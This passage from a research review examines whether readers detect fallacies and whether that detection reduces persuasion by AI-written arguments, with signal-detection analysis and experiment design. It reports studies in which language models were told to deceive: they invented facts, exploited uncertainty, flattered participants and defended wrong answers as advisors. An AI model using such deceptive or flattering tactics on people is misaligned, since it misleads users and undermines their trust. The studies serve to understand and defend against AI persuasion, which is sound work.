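The suspicious reader catches more fallacies than the selective reader but is worse at telling them from sound arguments. Given 100 fallacious arguments and 100 sound ones, the suspicious reader would judge 121 of the 200 correctly, and the selective reader 150.

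The index can also show whether something makes people worse at logic or only changes how readily they object. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) used it to reanalyse 22 studies, with 993 participants, of arguments such as "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers." This argument is invalid, but many people accept it because they know the conclusion is true. The reanalysis found that people were readier to call an argument valid when they believed its conclusion, whether or not it was valid. Believable conclusions generally didn't make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, although most theories of reasoning had implied that they would. The effect of belief seemed to depend on how good a person was at reasoning.

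The second view predicts that readers will miss fallacies on their own side and see them in sound arguments on the other side. A shift in the criterion would produce both mistakes, even in readers who could still tell good arguments from bad on each side. But people have little at stake in whether roses are flowers, so the result may not apply to subjects they care about.

### Emotional rewrites of textbook fallacies

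Chen and colleagues started with 200 short fallacies from teaching materials, 40 each of hasty generalization, ad hominem, appeal to majority, false cause and circular argument. Models then rewrote each one four times to make it more emotional, either by swapping in loaded words or by adding a sentence that told a story or described a vivid scene. For example, one argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence inviting readers to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room.

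The rewrites were supposed to preserve the original reasoning. In a pretest of eight models, 89 percent of the rewrites did. The researchers then kept four models and three techniques, mainly based on how well they preserved it. The participants were native English speakers in Britain or the United States who had completed higher education. Before starting, they were quizzed on naming five simple fallacies and got 3.8 right on average.

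Three people judged each argument, and the majority found a fallacy in about 91 percent of the originals and 86 percent of the rewrites. With only 200 originals, this five-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

Emotion had a clearer effect on how well participants named the type of fallacy. Chen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For ad hominem attacks, for example, it combines the share of attacks that participants labelled correctly with the share of their "ad hominem" labels that were right. Averaged over the fallacy types, the score fell 14.5 percent, from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the rewrites. The extra "none" answers can explain only part of this drop, so participants must also have named the wrong fallacy more often. That is a milder failure than answering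 "none", because someone who mistakes a false cause for a hasty generalization has still noticed that something is wrong.

The rewrites' extra length doesn't seem to be what made the fallacies harder to notice. In the pretest, loaded words added only about five words to an argument and stories about 25, yet their scores were almost the same (0.473 and 0.468). Painting a picture lowered scores less (0.505). Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words obscure the fallacy because they change the fallacious sentence itself.

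The rewrites scored only 0.04 standard deviations higher than the originals for convincingness. Participants gave 59 percent of the arguments the lowest rating, and the average was 1.67 out of 5. Stories raised the ratings most, but arguments with loaded words scored slightly below the originals, even though their fallacies were harder to name.

Participants rated arguments roughly one standard deviation higher when they found no fallacy. If they find no fallacy in five more arguments out of every hundred, the average rating should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the small rise observed. This doesn't prove that missing a fallacy makes an argument more convincing, since people who like an argument may not look as hard for its faults.

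### The emotions participants felt

Participants also chose the emotion they felt most strongly while reading each argument. They reported no emotion about half the time, and the models often failed to convey the intended emotion. Chen and colleagues therefore compared results by the emotion participants felt instead of the intended one.

| Emotion felt | F1 score for naming the fallacy | Convincingness compared with no emotion |
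|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | Higher |
| Anger | 0.501 | Lower |
| Surprise | 0.464 | No clear difference |
| Disgust | 0.461 | Lower |
| None | 0.437 | – |
| Sadness | 0.337 | Higher |
| Fear | 0.283 | Higher |

Chen and colleagues suggest that emotions can make fallacies convincing in two ways. Fear and sadness may interfere with reasoning, so people overlook the flaw. Enjoyment may make people more open to a conclusion even when they see the flaw in the argument for it.

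Enjoyment had a higher F1 than fear and sadness, but was not reliably better than no emotion. Even the differences from fear and sadness could be due to chance, because the seven rows form 21 possible pairs. The smallest p-value for any pair was 0.008, and a strict correction for 21 comparisons would require about 0.002.

Readers' emotions were not assigned at random, so spotting or missing a fallacy may also have affected how they felt. A person who sees through a silly argument about ferrets may enjoy it for that reason, and a person who accepts an argument about a danger has a reason to be afraid. Readers who enjoyed an argument would then detect fallacies better than readers who were afraid, even if neither emotion affected anyone's reasoning.

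### Why 91 percent may not be impressive

The 1,000 arguments included no sound ones, so d′ can't be calculated. Five of the six options for each argument were fallacies, so someone picking at random would have called 83 percent of the arguments fallacious. Participants called 87 percent fallacious, which is only slightly more. Their F1 scores for naming the type of fallacy were far above chance, so they weren't guessing, but people who are good at naming fallacies can still see them in sound arguments.

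Without false-alarm rates, the effect of emotion is also hard to interpret. Suppose participants would have called 70 percent of sound arguments fallacious in plain wording and 60 percent in emotional wording. Their d′ would then have been about 0.8 in both cases, so emotion would have made them more lenient but no worse at telling fallacies from sound arguments. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* draws the same distinction for logic puzzles, where the number of "yes" answers can change just because people's criterion shifts. The lower F1 scores suggest that emotion made people somewhat worse at naming fallacies, but they don't show whether it made them worse at distinguishing fallacies from sound arguments.

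Some of the apparent misses may also have been correct answers. Participants were told to choose "none" if they saw a fallacy that wasn't on the list, so anyone who thought an argument was a slippery slope had to give the same answer as someone who saw nothing wrong. Agreement on the choice of fallacy was also low, with an average kappa of 0.30.

### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

The sound arguments in a test need to use the same patterns as the fallacies. If every appeal to an expert is fallacious, and the sound arguments never mention experts, a reader can get a perfect score by objecting whenever an expert appears. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) shows that common test collections have this weakness. Two annotators searched 183 non-fallacious items from four collections for sound arguments that used the same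 pattern as one of the fallacies, such as a fair appeal to a qualified climatologist, and found three.

Singh and colleagues then had a model write the missing look-alikes. A detector trained on the CoCoLoFa comments wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the collection's non-fallacious comments but 58.9 percent of the look-alikes. When the researchers gave it careful arguments that followed a different pattern from the original fallacy, it usually named the fallacy with the new pattern. The detector had learned to recognize patterns of argument, but not to judge whether a pattern was used properly.

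General-purpose models did better, though not consistently. When asked to name any fallacy, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1 percent of the ordinary comments and 37.6 percent of the look-alikes, while Qwen3.6-27B flagged about a third of each. When asked a yes-or-no question, all three models tested flagged the look-alikes less often than the ordinary comments.

Limited evidence on how people handle the look-alikes comes from three annotators, who judged 72 of them mixed with eight real fallacies. The annotators caught seven, seven and six of the fallacies, a hit rate of 83 percent. As a panel, they confirmed 67 of the look-alikes as sound. If the other five were also sound, the false alarm rate was about 7 percent and d′ was roughly 2.4, much better than the selective reader's 1.4. But unlike ordinary readers, the annotators were given the name of each argument's pattern and the critical question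 the argument had to answer. The result suggests that people can separate good uses of a pattern from bad ones when someone tells them what to check.

### The effect of a source label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, did include non-fallacious arguments. They recruited 505 adults in the United States and showed each one 32 comments on news stories, with half of the comments fallacious. The comments came from CoCoLoFa, so people had written them with a model's help. They chose 48 stories on fairly neutral subjects, such as culture and digital rights. For each story, some participants saw a fallacious comment and others saw a non-fallacious one. Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

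Before each participant began, the researchers either said that all the comments were written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance or by AI with human assistance, or said nothing about the source. The comments were the same whatever the label.

| Source label | Non-fallacious comments | Fallacious comments | Fallacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
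| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Without a label, participants rated fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than non-fallacious ones, a gap of 37 percent of the scale's range. The Dutch pupils marked down personal attacks by a similar amount, 40 percent of their scale. The "human" label reduced the gap by about 70 percent but did not eliminate it.

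The "AI" label made almost no difference compared with no label, so participants weren't especially hard on AI. But they were much more forgiving when they thought a person was mainly responsible. This fits their explanations, in which many took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas with some polishing, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas that a person had checked.

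The labels also did more than shift the criterion, because the "human" label raised the ratings of fallacious comments only. If it had simply made people more generous, it should also have raised the ratings of non-fallacious comments, which had room to rise at about 3.8 out of 5. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put a human first also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues think these participants relied more on the label and less on the reasoning, as the second view would predict.

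Some of the leniency might be reasonable. Suppose a comment says that nobody should use a new app because three of the writer's friends had trouble with it. This is a hasty generalization, but if a person wrote it, the friends' experience is at least some evidence, whereas a model has no friends to report on. On the third view, the source can affect an argument's strength in this way. But this can't easily justify the whole effect, because readers were asked about logical accuracy, and many of the fallacies, such as appeals to tradition, don't depend on the writer's experience.

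Participants didn't seem to notice that they were judging less well. Their confidence was similar under all the labels, at just under 4 out of 5. Only those who saw no label were less confident about fallacious comments than about the others, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93). Participants trusted the commenter most under the "human" label. When ranking the five kinds of source by preference, 461 of the 505 participants put undisclosed sources last, although those who saw no label had penalized fallacies the most.

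About 18 percent of participants misremembered which label they had seen, and the group told "AI with human assistance" made the most mistakes. Leaving out the participants who misremembered hardly changed the ratings.

The penalties might have been smaller if the non-fallacious comments had been harder to tell apart from fallacies. The two annotators in Singh and colleagues' study checked thirty of CoCoLoFa's non-fallacious comments and found only one that used the same pattern as a fallacy. A participant in Nahar and colleagues' experiment could therefore have done well by distrusting any mention of tradition, without asking whether the tradition was a good reason. That shortcut can't explain the effect of the labels, though, since every group judged the same comments.

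### How three models rated the same comments

Nahar and colleagues gave the comments, labels and rating scales to three models from 2025. The table shows the fallacy penalties for people and models.

| Rater | No label | "AI" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.47 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

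The source labels had little effect on any of the models' ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as experts in logic, made their ratings stricter, but the labels had almost as little effect as before.

It is less clear whether the models were better or worse than people at penalizing fallacies. People without a label did best by the table's figures, which are estimates from a statistical model. But the plain averages of the models' ratings give larger penalties without a label: 1.90 for Gemini, 1.35 for GPT-5.2 and 1.29 for Claude. By that measure, Gemini did better than people. The models were also more confident than people, averaging between about 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5, and Claude was more confident about fallacious comments than about non-fallacious ones.

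People and models were lenient towards different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, and low ones to slippery slopes and appeals to majority. The models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people and models could usefully check each other's judgments.

The pattern in people's ratings may have another explanation. The two CoCoLoFa experts also agreed least on hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while they agreed fairly well on slippery slopes and appeals to majority. Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable judgments about comments that were not clearly fallacious. The order of difficulty also differs from that in the Finnish study, where slippery slopes were among the hardest to spot.

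### Reading without being asked to look

In both experiments, participants knew to look for bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave them definitions, examples and a quiz. Nahar and colleagues briefly introduced the subject and asked about the logic of every comment. People scrolling through comments online get no such prompting. The "human" label had a large effect even on people who were trying to judge logic, so it may well have a larger effect on people who aren't.

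Fallacies were also unusually common in these experiments. They made up half of the comments in one and all of the arguments in the other, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that people probably encounter them less often in everyday life. When fallacies are rarer, a reader who calls an argument fallacious is less likely to be right. The selective reader flags 80 percent of fallacious arguments and 30 percent of sound ones. If half of all arguments are fallacious, about 73 percent of the ones she flags are fallacious. If only ten in a hundred are, she flags eight of them along with 27 of the 90 sound ones, so she is right less than a quarter of the time when she flags an argument.

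A sensible reader would respond by requiring stronger evidence before calling an argument fallacious. If she wrongly flagged only 5 percent of sound comments, and her ability to tell good arguments from bad (d′) stayed the same, she would catch 39 percent of the fallacies. A reader could therefore detect a high share of fallacies in an experiment and still miss most of them in ordinary reading, even with the same ability.

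Neither experiment measured discounting, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of a conclusion before and after reading the argument for it. A participant could give a comment 2 out of 5 for logic and, like the retired statistician, still be persuaded by it.

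## Whether a fallacy makes an AI argument less persuasive

Two large experiments have measured people's beliefs before and after they read AI-written arguments of varying quality. The researchers did not closely match sound and fallacious texts in either experiment, so the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Explanations of true and false headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the experiment with GPT-3's explanations of headlines. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (false) to 5 (true), and another 610 people rated trivia statements. The researchers call the AI system's feedback "honest" when its verdict was right and "deceptive" when it was wrong.

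To get the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3 twelve examples from a fact-checking collection and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They favoured completions that stayed close to the headline's meaning and repeated few words. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

Adding up the paper's regression estimates gives these average final ratings:

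| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect on belief came from the wrong verdict itself. For false headlines, a wrong verdict left belief 0.71 points higher than a right verdict did, and the explanation added another 0.25. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.25. For false trivia statements, a deceptive explanation added nothing to the verdict's effect. A reader who saw through every bad explanation could therefore still have been misled by the verdict, which contains no reasoning to criticize.

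Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points depending on the statements. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may share the novelty and emotional content that help false news spread. A simpler possibility is that many participants had already judged the headline correctly, so an honest explanation gave them little reason to change their ratings.

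### What happened when the explanation was irrelevant

The researchers also broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion to judge its logic. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and invalid, meaning irrelevant, if the verdict's truth didn't depend on it. GPT-3 was not told to write a slippery slope, a false cause or any other named fallacy.

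If readers discount invalid explanations, a bad argument that a headline is true should leave belief lower than a good one would, and a bad argument that it is false should leave belief higher. The paper's estimates give these averages:

| Explanation | Valid | Invalid | Difference | Direction if readers discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a false headline is true | 2.58 | 2.35 | −0.23 | Lower |
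| Says a false headline is false | 1.66 | 1.78 | +0.12 | Higher |
| Says a true headline is false | 2.48 | 2.46 | −0.02 | Higher |
| Says a true headline is true | 3.70 | 3.72 | +0.02 | Lower |

The paper's main estimate for validity, −0.35 (p = 0.02), combines the two rows on false headlines. Beliefs after deceptive and honest explanations differed by 0.92 points when the explanations were valid but by only 0.57 points when they were invalid, a reduction of more than a third.

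There is no sign of a discount for true headlines. The paper's text gives an estimate of −0.31 (p = 0.13), but its results table has +0.31. This number is the difference between the effect of invalidity on true headlines and its effect on false ones. Adding the table's +0.31 to the −0.35 for false headlines gives −0.04 for true ones, so invalid explanations divided beliefs about true headlines almost as much as valid ones did. With a p-value of 0.13, the difference between true and false headlines could itself be chance. For trivia statements, the estimate that corresponds to −0.35 was only −0.13, which could also be chance.

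The validity estimates also seem to include people who never saw an explanation. Among people who read a deceptive explanation of a false headline, the average final rating was 2.64, which can't be the average of two groups that ended at 2.58 and 2.35 because it is higher than both. People who saw only a verdict can't have reacted to an explanation's logic, so including them could hide part of a real discount or otherwise distort it.

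The valid and invalid explanations also covered different headlines, because each headline had only one deceptive explanation. GPT-3 may have produced relevant-sounding support more easily for the more believable false headlines. Readers would then have believed those headlines more even if they had ignored the reasoning. The researchers found no significant differences between conditions in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, but those checks don't measure how believable the headlines were.

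The comparison also isn't between good and bad arguments, because a valid argument for a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. So the valid deceptive explanations must have contained false claims, while the invalid ones could have consisted entirely of true but irrelevant facts. If the discount is real, it shows that an invented fact that would prove the conclusion if it were true persuades people more than an irrelevant fact does. That is some evidence that readers follow the connection between a reason and a conclusion, as the first view holds, but it doesn't show that they can avoid false conclusions by checking the logic.

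People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence was the cause. But participants rated their knowledge only after rating the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

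### Eight ways to deceive a reader

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, compared deceptive arguments with factual ones. They took 3,360 arguments that models from four companies had written with permission to deceive and sorted the tricks in them into eight strategies. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, then wrote new arguments of 250 to 300 words, each using one strategy. Other arguments used only facts or combined three strategies.

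The 602 participants were split into ten groups of about 60, one for each kind of argument. Each person read arguments on ten topics on which opinions were not strongly polarized, such as lab-grown meat and rules for drones. Five arguments supported the person's initial opinion and five opposed it. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

| Strategy | What the argument does | More persuasive than facts to readers who disagreed? |
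|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects them misleadingly | Yes |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges critics to disprove it | Yes |
| Logical fallacies | Gives premises that don't support the conclusion | Not clearly |
| Topic manipulation | Distorts the opposing view or attacks the people who hold it | Not clearly |
| Authority misuse | Invents or misuses expert support | Not clearly |
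| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | Not clearly |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, pity or hope instead of reasons | Not clearly |
| Manipulative framing | Relies on loaded words and metaphors | Not clearly |

Information manipulation moved opinions in the intended direction 69.7 percent of the time when the argument opposed the reader's view, and 35.2 percent when it supported it. The figures for uncertainty exploitation were 57.3 and 28.2 percent. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a reader who starts at 6 out of 7 can move up only one point but down five. This doesn't affect the comparisons with the factual arguments, because those also opposed some readers and supported others.

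The category called "logical fallacies" leaves out some strategies that are also fallacious. One example from the category is the argument that social media platforms should be responsible for their content because journalists are responsible for their articles. Among the other strategies, uncertainty exploitation is close to an appeal to ignorance, topic manipulation includes ad hominem attacks, and appeals to social norms include appeals to majority. So one fallacious strategy persuaded opponents more than facts did, and the others were not clearly more or less persuasive than facts.

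This result is some evidence against the view that readers give fallacies less weight. If they did, several of these groups should have been persuaded less than the group that read facts. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in persuasion. With 60 people in each group, a difference had to be about half a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and Yeo and colleagues also corrected for making many comparisons, which made detection harder. Each strategy's result also comes from only twenty texts, and the factual texts contained different information from the fallacious ones.

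The most effective strategy, information manipulation, didn't require bad reasoning. Similarly, with false headlines, valid explanations with false premises seem to have persuaded people more than irrelevant ones did. Checking the logic does little to help readers spot manipulated information or false premises.

In Yeo and colleagues' study, participants who said they were familiar with a topic changed their views less when an argument opposed them, especially if it used uncertainty exploitation or information manipulation. Danry and colleagues found the opposite for self-rated knowledge, perhaps because Yeo and colleagues asked about familiarity before people read the argument. Participants who did better on the test of resisting tempting answers were also harder to persuade, most clearly when the argument used topic manipulation or manipulative framing.

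How important a topic was to participants made no overall difference, but emotional manipulation and manipulative framing had more influence on people who cared less about the topic. In the logical fallacies group, Yeo and colleagues report no advantage for people who cared more, although Petty and colleagues' exam experiment would suggest that such people should generally be better at rejecting weak reasons.

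### Doubting the details and believing the story

When Yeo and colleagues asked people why they had changed their minds, 52.8 percent said the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning, and 49.1 percent said it helped them see the problem in a new way. The researchers also had ten other participants think aloud while reading texts that used the two most effective strategies. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but still found the situation plausible without the numbers. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars, read invented research figures about its environmental benefits and doubted them, but still moved to a neutral position.

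Like the retired statistician, these readers noticed something wrong with the evidence and still changed their minds. That may not have been irrational. Electric cars have no exhaust fumes, so a reader who rejects an invented percentage still has a reason to think that replacing petrol cars would clean the air. A reader who hadn't considered that reason before could fairly change their opinion somewhat. It would be a mistake to change it as much as if the percentage were true, but ten interviews can't show whether anyone did.

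Uncertainty exploitation worked differently, by moving the discussion from present facts to distant or large-scale dangers that nobody could rule out. One participant had worried about drones with hidden cameras but came to support regulation more broadly after reading about collisions with aircraft. Another said that such arguments seem stronger because no one knows the future. As with slippery slopes, the caution a possible disaster justifies depends on its probability, and a challenge to prove that it won't happen provides no evidence of how likely it is.

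### Does noticing a fallacy reduce its effect?

Chen and colleagues found a link between missing a fallacy and being convinced, but either one could cause the other. To test whether noticing a fallacy makes people discount the argument, researchers can make some people better at noticing fallacies and see whether their beliefs change too.

In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) gave 58 German undergraduates a half-hour lesson on five fallacies, including false cause, slippery slope and begging the question (a circular argument). Another 58 had a lesson of similar length about fake news. At the start of the fallacy lesson, only three of its 58 students recognized that all five sample arguments were fallacious.

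About a week later, the students who had studied fallacies were much better at spotting and explaining them than the students who had studied fake news, by 1.07 standard deviations. But they were no better at telling real news from fake. On a seven-point accuracy scale, they rated real stories about 1.1 points higher than fake ones, compared with about 1.3 points for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

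Hruschka and Appel argue that the fallacy lesson helped by improving students' reasoning, and that the other lesson helped in some different way. They point to a correlation of 0.37 between students' skill at analysing fallacies and their ability to tell real news from fake. But careful students may be good at both. Skill with fallacies was also more clearly associated with believing real news than with doubting fake news. The study had no group without a lesson, so it can't show whether either lesson improved students' judgment of news.

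The study therefore shows that a short lesson can help readers spot fallacies for at least a week, but not that spotting fallacies better makes readers discount the arguments that contain them. Fake news may be a poor test of this, because a made-up story need not contain any fallacies.

Another approach is to prompt people as they read. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had an AI system turn its explanation of whether a statement was logical into a question for the reader. In their experiment with 204 people, participants judged logically flawed statements more accurately with these questions than with no feedback, or even with explanations from a system that was always right. The experiment measured whether people judged the logic correctly, but not how much they believed the conclusions afterwards. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*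 recommends the technique for helping people spot fallacies, but warns that measures against relying too much on AI can backfire.

The clearest effect on belief comes from a warning that doesn't mention fallacies. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans in total talked with a model that was trying to change their political opinions. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read that models can sound confident, can have instructions to persuade, and may present information selectively.

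The warning reduced the average change in opinion by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this gave no clear additional protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

Halving a model's influence is a large effect for a warning of a few sentences, but it doesn't show that people became better judges of arguments. Suppose that, without a warning, a sound argument moves readers 10 points and a fallacious one moves them 8. Readers who become more cautious about everything might move 5 and 4 points instead, while readers who start checking the reasoning might move 8 and 1. In both cases, the average change falls from 9 points to 4.5. Orchinik and Rand didn't separate sound arguments from fallacious ones, so their results fit either possibility.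 They say future work should try to make people more discerning and not just more sceptical.

General caution can still be sensible because a model may leave out contrary evidence, but a reader can allow for that without noticing any fallacies.

### A direct comparison

No experiment appears to have compared closely matched sound and fallacious AI-written arguments and measured readers' beliefs before and after reading them. Mouchel and colleagues have thousands of pairs but used them to train models, and the Talk2AI researchers didn't assign fallacies at random. The Nijmegen exam study came close to this design in 2002, but it used human-written texts and only fifteen students for each version.

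Such an experiment could use the two matched arguments about Harbour Road. Half the participants would read the version with 120 and 75 crashes, and half the version with 8 and 5. Before and after reading, they would rate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely it is that the cameras reduced crashes. The second scale should start blank. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the slider started at the participant's earlier answer, so the easiest response was to leave it there.

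Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far readers should move. Suppose the cameras either do nothing or cut crashes by 30 percent, and the numbers otherwise vary only by chance. If the cameras do nothing, each crash is as likely to fall in the later period as in the earlier one. If they work, there are 70 later crashes for every 100 earlier ones, so the chance that a crash falls in the later period is 70 ÷ 170, or 0.41. For the version with 8 and 5 crashes, the likelihood ratio is

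(0.59<sup>8</sup> × 0.41<sup>5</sup>) ÷ 0.5<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.4

A reader who starts at 50 percent should therefore end at about 58 percent. With 120 and 75 crashes, the ratio is about 140, and the reader should end at about 99 percent. Real crash numbers vary for more reasons than this calculation allows for, so 99 percent is too high. But the two versions should still have very different effects. If they moved people equally, readers would be ignoring an important difference.

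The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If *d* is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 1,568 people per group. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment of this size could detect a difference of 2 points. That is about a twentieth of the 41-point difference calculated above, so even very weak discounting would probably show up.

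If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for initial beliefs means the experiment needs only about half as many participants (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or roughly 800 per group.

The same experiment could test whether noticing a fallacy makes readers discount the argument. Half of each group could first have a lesson like Hruschka and Appel's, or a session with an AI tutor designed to teach through questions, like the one in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The other half would have a lesson on an unrelated topic. Everyone would say whether the argument was fallacious after the final belief rating, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for flaws.

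If training makes readers change their beliefs less after fallacious arguments but not after sound ones, noticing a fallacy probably does make readers discount the argument. If their beliefs change less after both, the training has only made them more cautious. If they label the arguments more accurately but their beliefs change as much as before, detection alone offers little protection. To detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in the size of the discount, researchers would need about 12,500 people in total, four times as many as for a simple comparison of two groups, because they would be comparing two differences. Adjusting for readers' initial ratings could reduce that number.

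## Whether readers resist AI arguments for false conclusions

Questions with provable answers offer a less direct test, because any supposed proof of a wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step. Suppose a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, one doubling earlier. A model told to argue for day 5 might write that the jar takes ten days to fill, so it must be half full after half that time. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The model could instead use the false premise that the starter grows by the same amount each day, which would imply that five days of growth fill half the jar.

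If readers noticed such flaws and took them into account, a model would persuade more people of true answers than of false ones. If it persuades equally well in both cases, readers either missed the flaws or accepted the conclusion despite them. Such a result can't show which kind of flaw they missed. Even in the sourdough example, the bad inference becomes a false premise once the model states its hidden assumption about steady growth.

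This reasoning strictly applies only to arguments that claim to settle a question. A clean test result is fair evidence that a drug is safe even if the drug is toxic, so a reader it persuades may not have missed any flaw. A truth advantage also doesn't prove that readers checked the logic. They may already know the answer, or the model may write better arguments for true claims, as Shen and colleagues found.

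### Conversations with an advisor who may be wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in most conversations in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it had instructions to argue for one side.

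In Experiment 1, with 123 students, the model defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the final conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant on a question where the participant felt unsure (21 percent confident on average). It persuaded participants 82 percent of the time when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that true answers were more persuasive.

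But people who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 percent would have switched answers by chance. Participants could also have trusted the advisor without following its argument.

### Confidence and the truth advantage

True answers did have an advantage when participants were more confident. The table combines data from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant. It leaves out the middle conversations, where an advisor defending a false answer had often been wrong before.

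| Advisor and conversation | Participants' average confidence | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, first | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Model, final | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Model, both | 65% | 81% | 71% |
| Human, first | 86% | 51% | 43% |
| Human, final | 89% | 65% | 33% |
| Human, both | 88% | 59% | 34% |

According to the researchers' statistical model, participants who were 50 percent confident in a wrong answer accepted the correction 83 percent of the time, and those who were 50 percent confident in a right answer gave it up 82 percent of the time. At 90 percent confidence, those rates fell to 77 and 60 percent. Greater confidence therefore made people less likely to change their answers, and this effect was much stronger when the answers were right.

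One explanation is that people who were confident and right already knew the answer. Experiment 3, with 420 students, provides some evidence against this. Half of the participants had no conversations and saw only a message stating which answer was supposedly correct. Among participants who got no feedback, these hints changed minds over the first four questions 25 percent of the time when they were true and 32 percent when they were false. Conversations changed minds 81 percent of the time for true answers and 48 percent for false ones. If participants had resisted false answers only because they knew better, they should have resisted false hints too. Something in the conversations seems to have helped them tell true answers from false ones, as one would expect if readers can judge arguments.

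The same experiment shows how persuasive a flawed case can be. For the final question, the advisor always defended the wrong answer to a question the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. Participants were persuaded 17 percent of the time by the bare hint and 42 percent of the time by the conversation. In Danry and colleagues' headline experiment, most of the effect came from the AI system's verdict, but here the conversation added more than the verdict achieved alone.

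The extra success may not have come from the arguments. A model labelled the persuasive tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the most closely linked to success. When the advisor's opening message included flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, because flattery wasn't assigned at random.

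### Invented facts or faulty reasoning

The labels can't show whether participants missed bad logic or false information, because the category "false statements" combines invented facts, faulty reasoning and faulty arithmetic. The labelling instructions also had a tag for merely repeating a false answer, so an advisor could hardly defend one without making false statements. The models made false statements in 94 percent of conversations in which they defended false answers and 7 percent of those in which they defended true ones.

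A separate category, "misleading statements", is closer to fallacies. It covers true but irrelevant facts, important omissions and real scientific principles applied wrongly. Such statements appeared in 68 percent of the conversations in which models argued for false answers, and conversations that contained them had about 1.5 times the odds of success. But two people labelling the same conversations agreed poorly on this category (a kappa of 0.36), and misleading statements almost always appeared alongside false ones.

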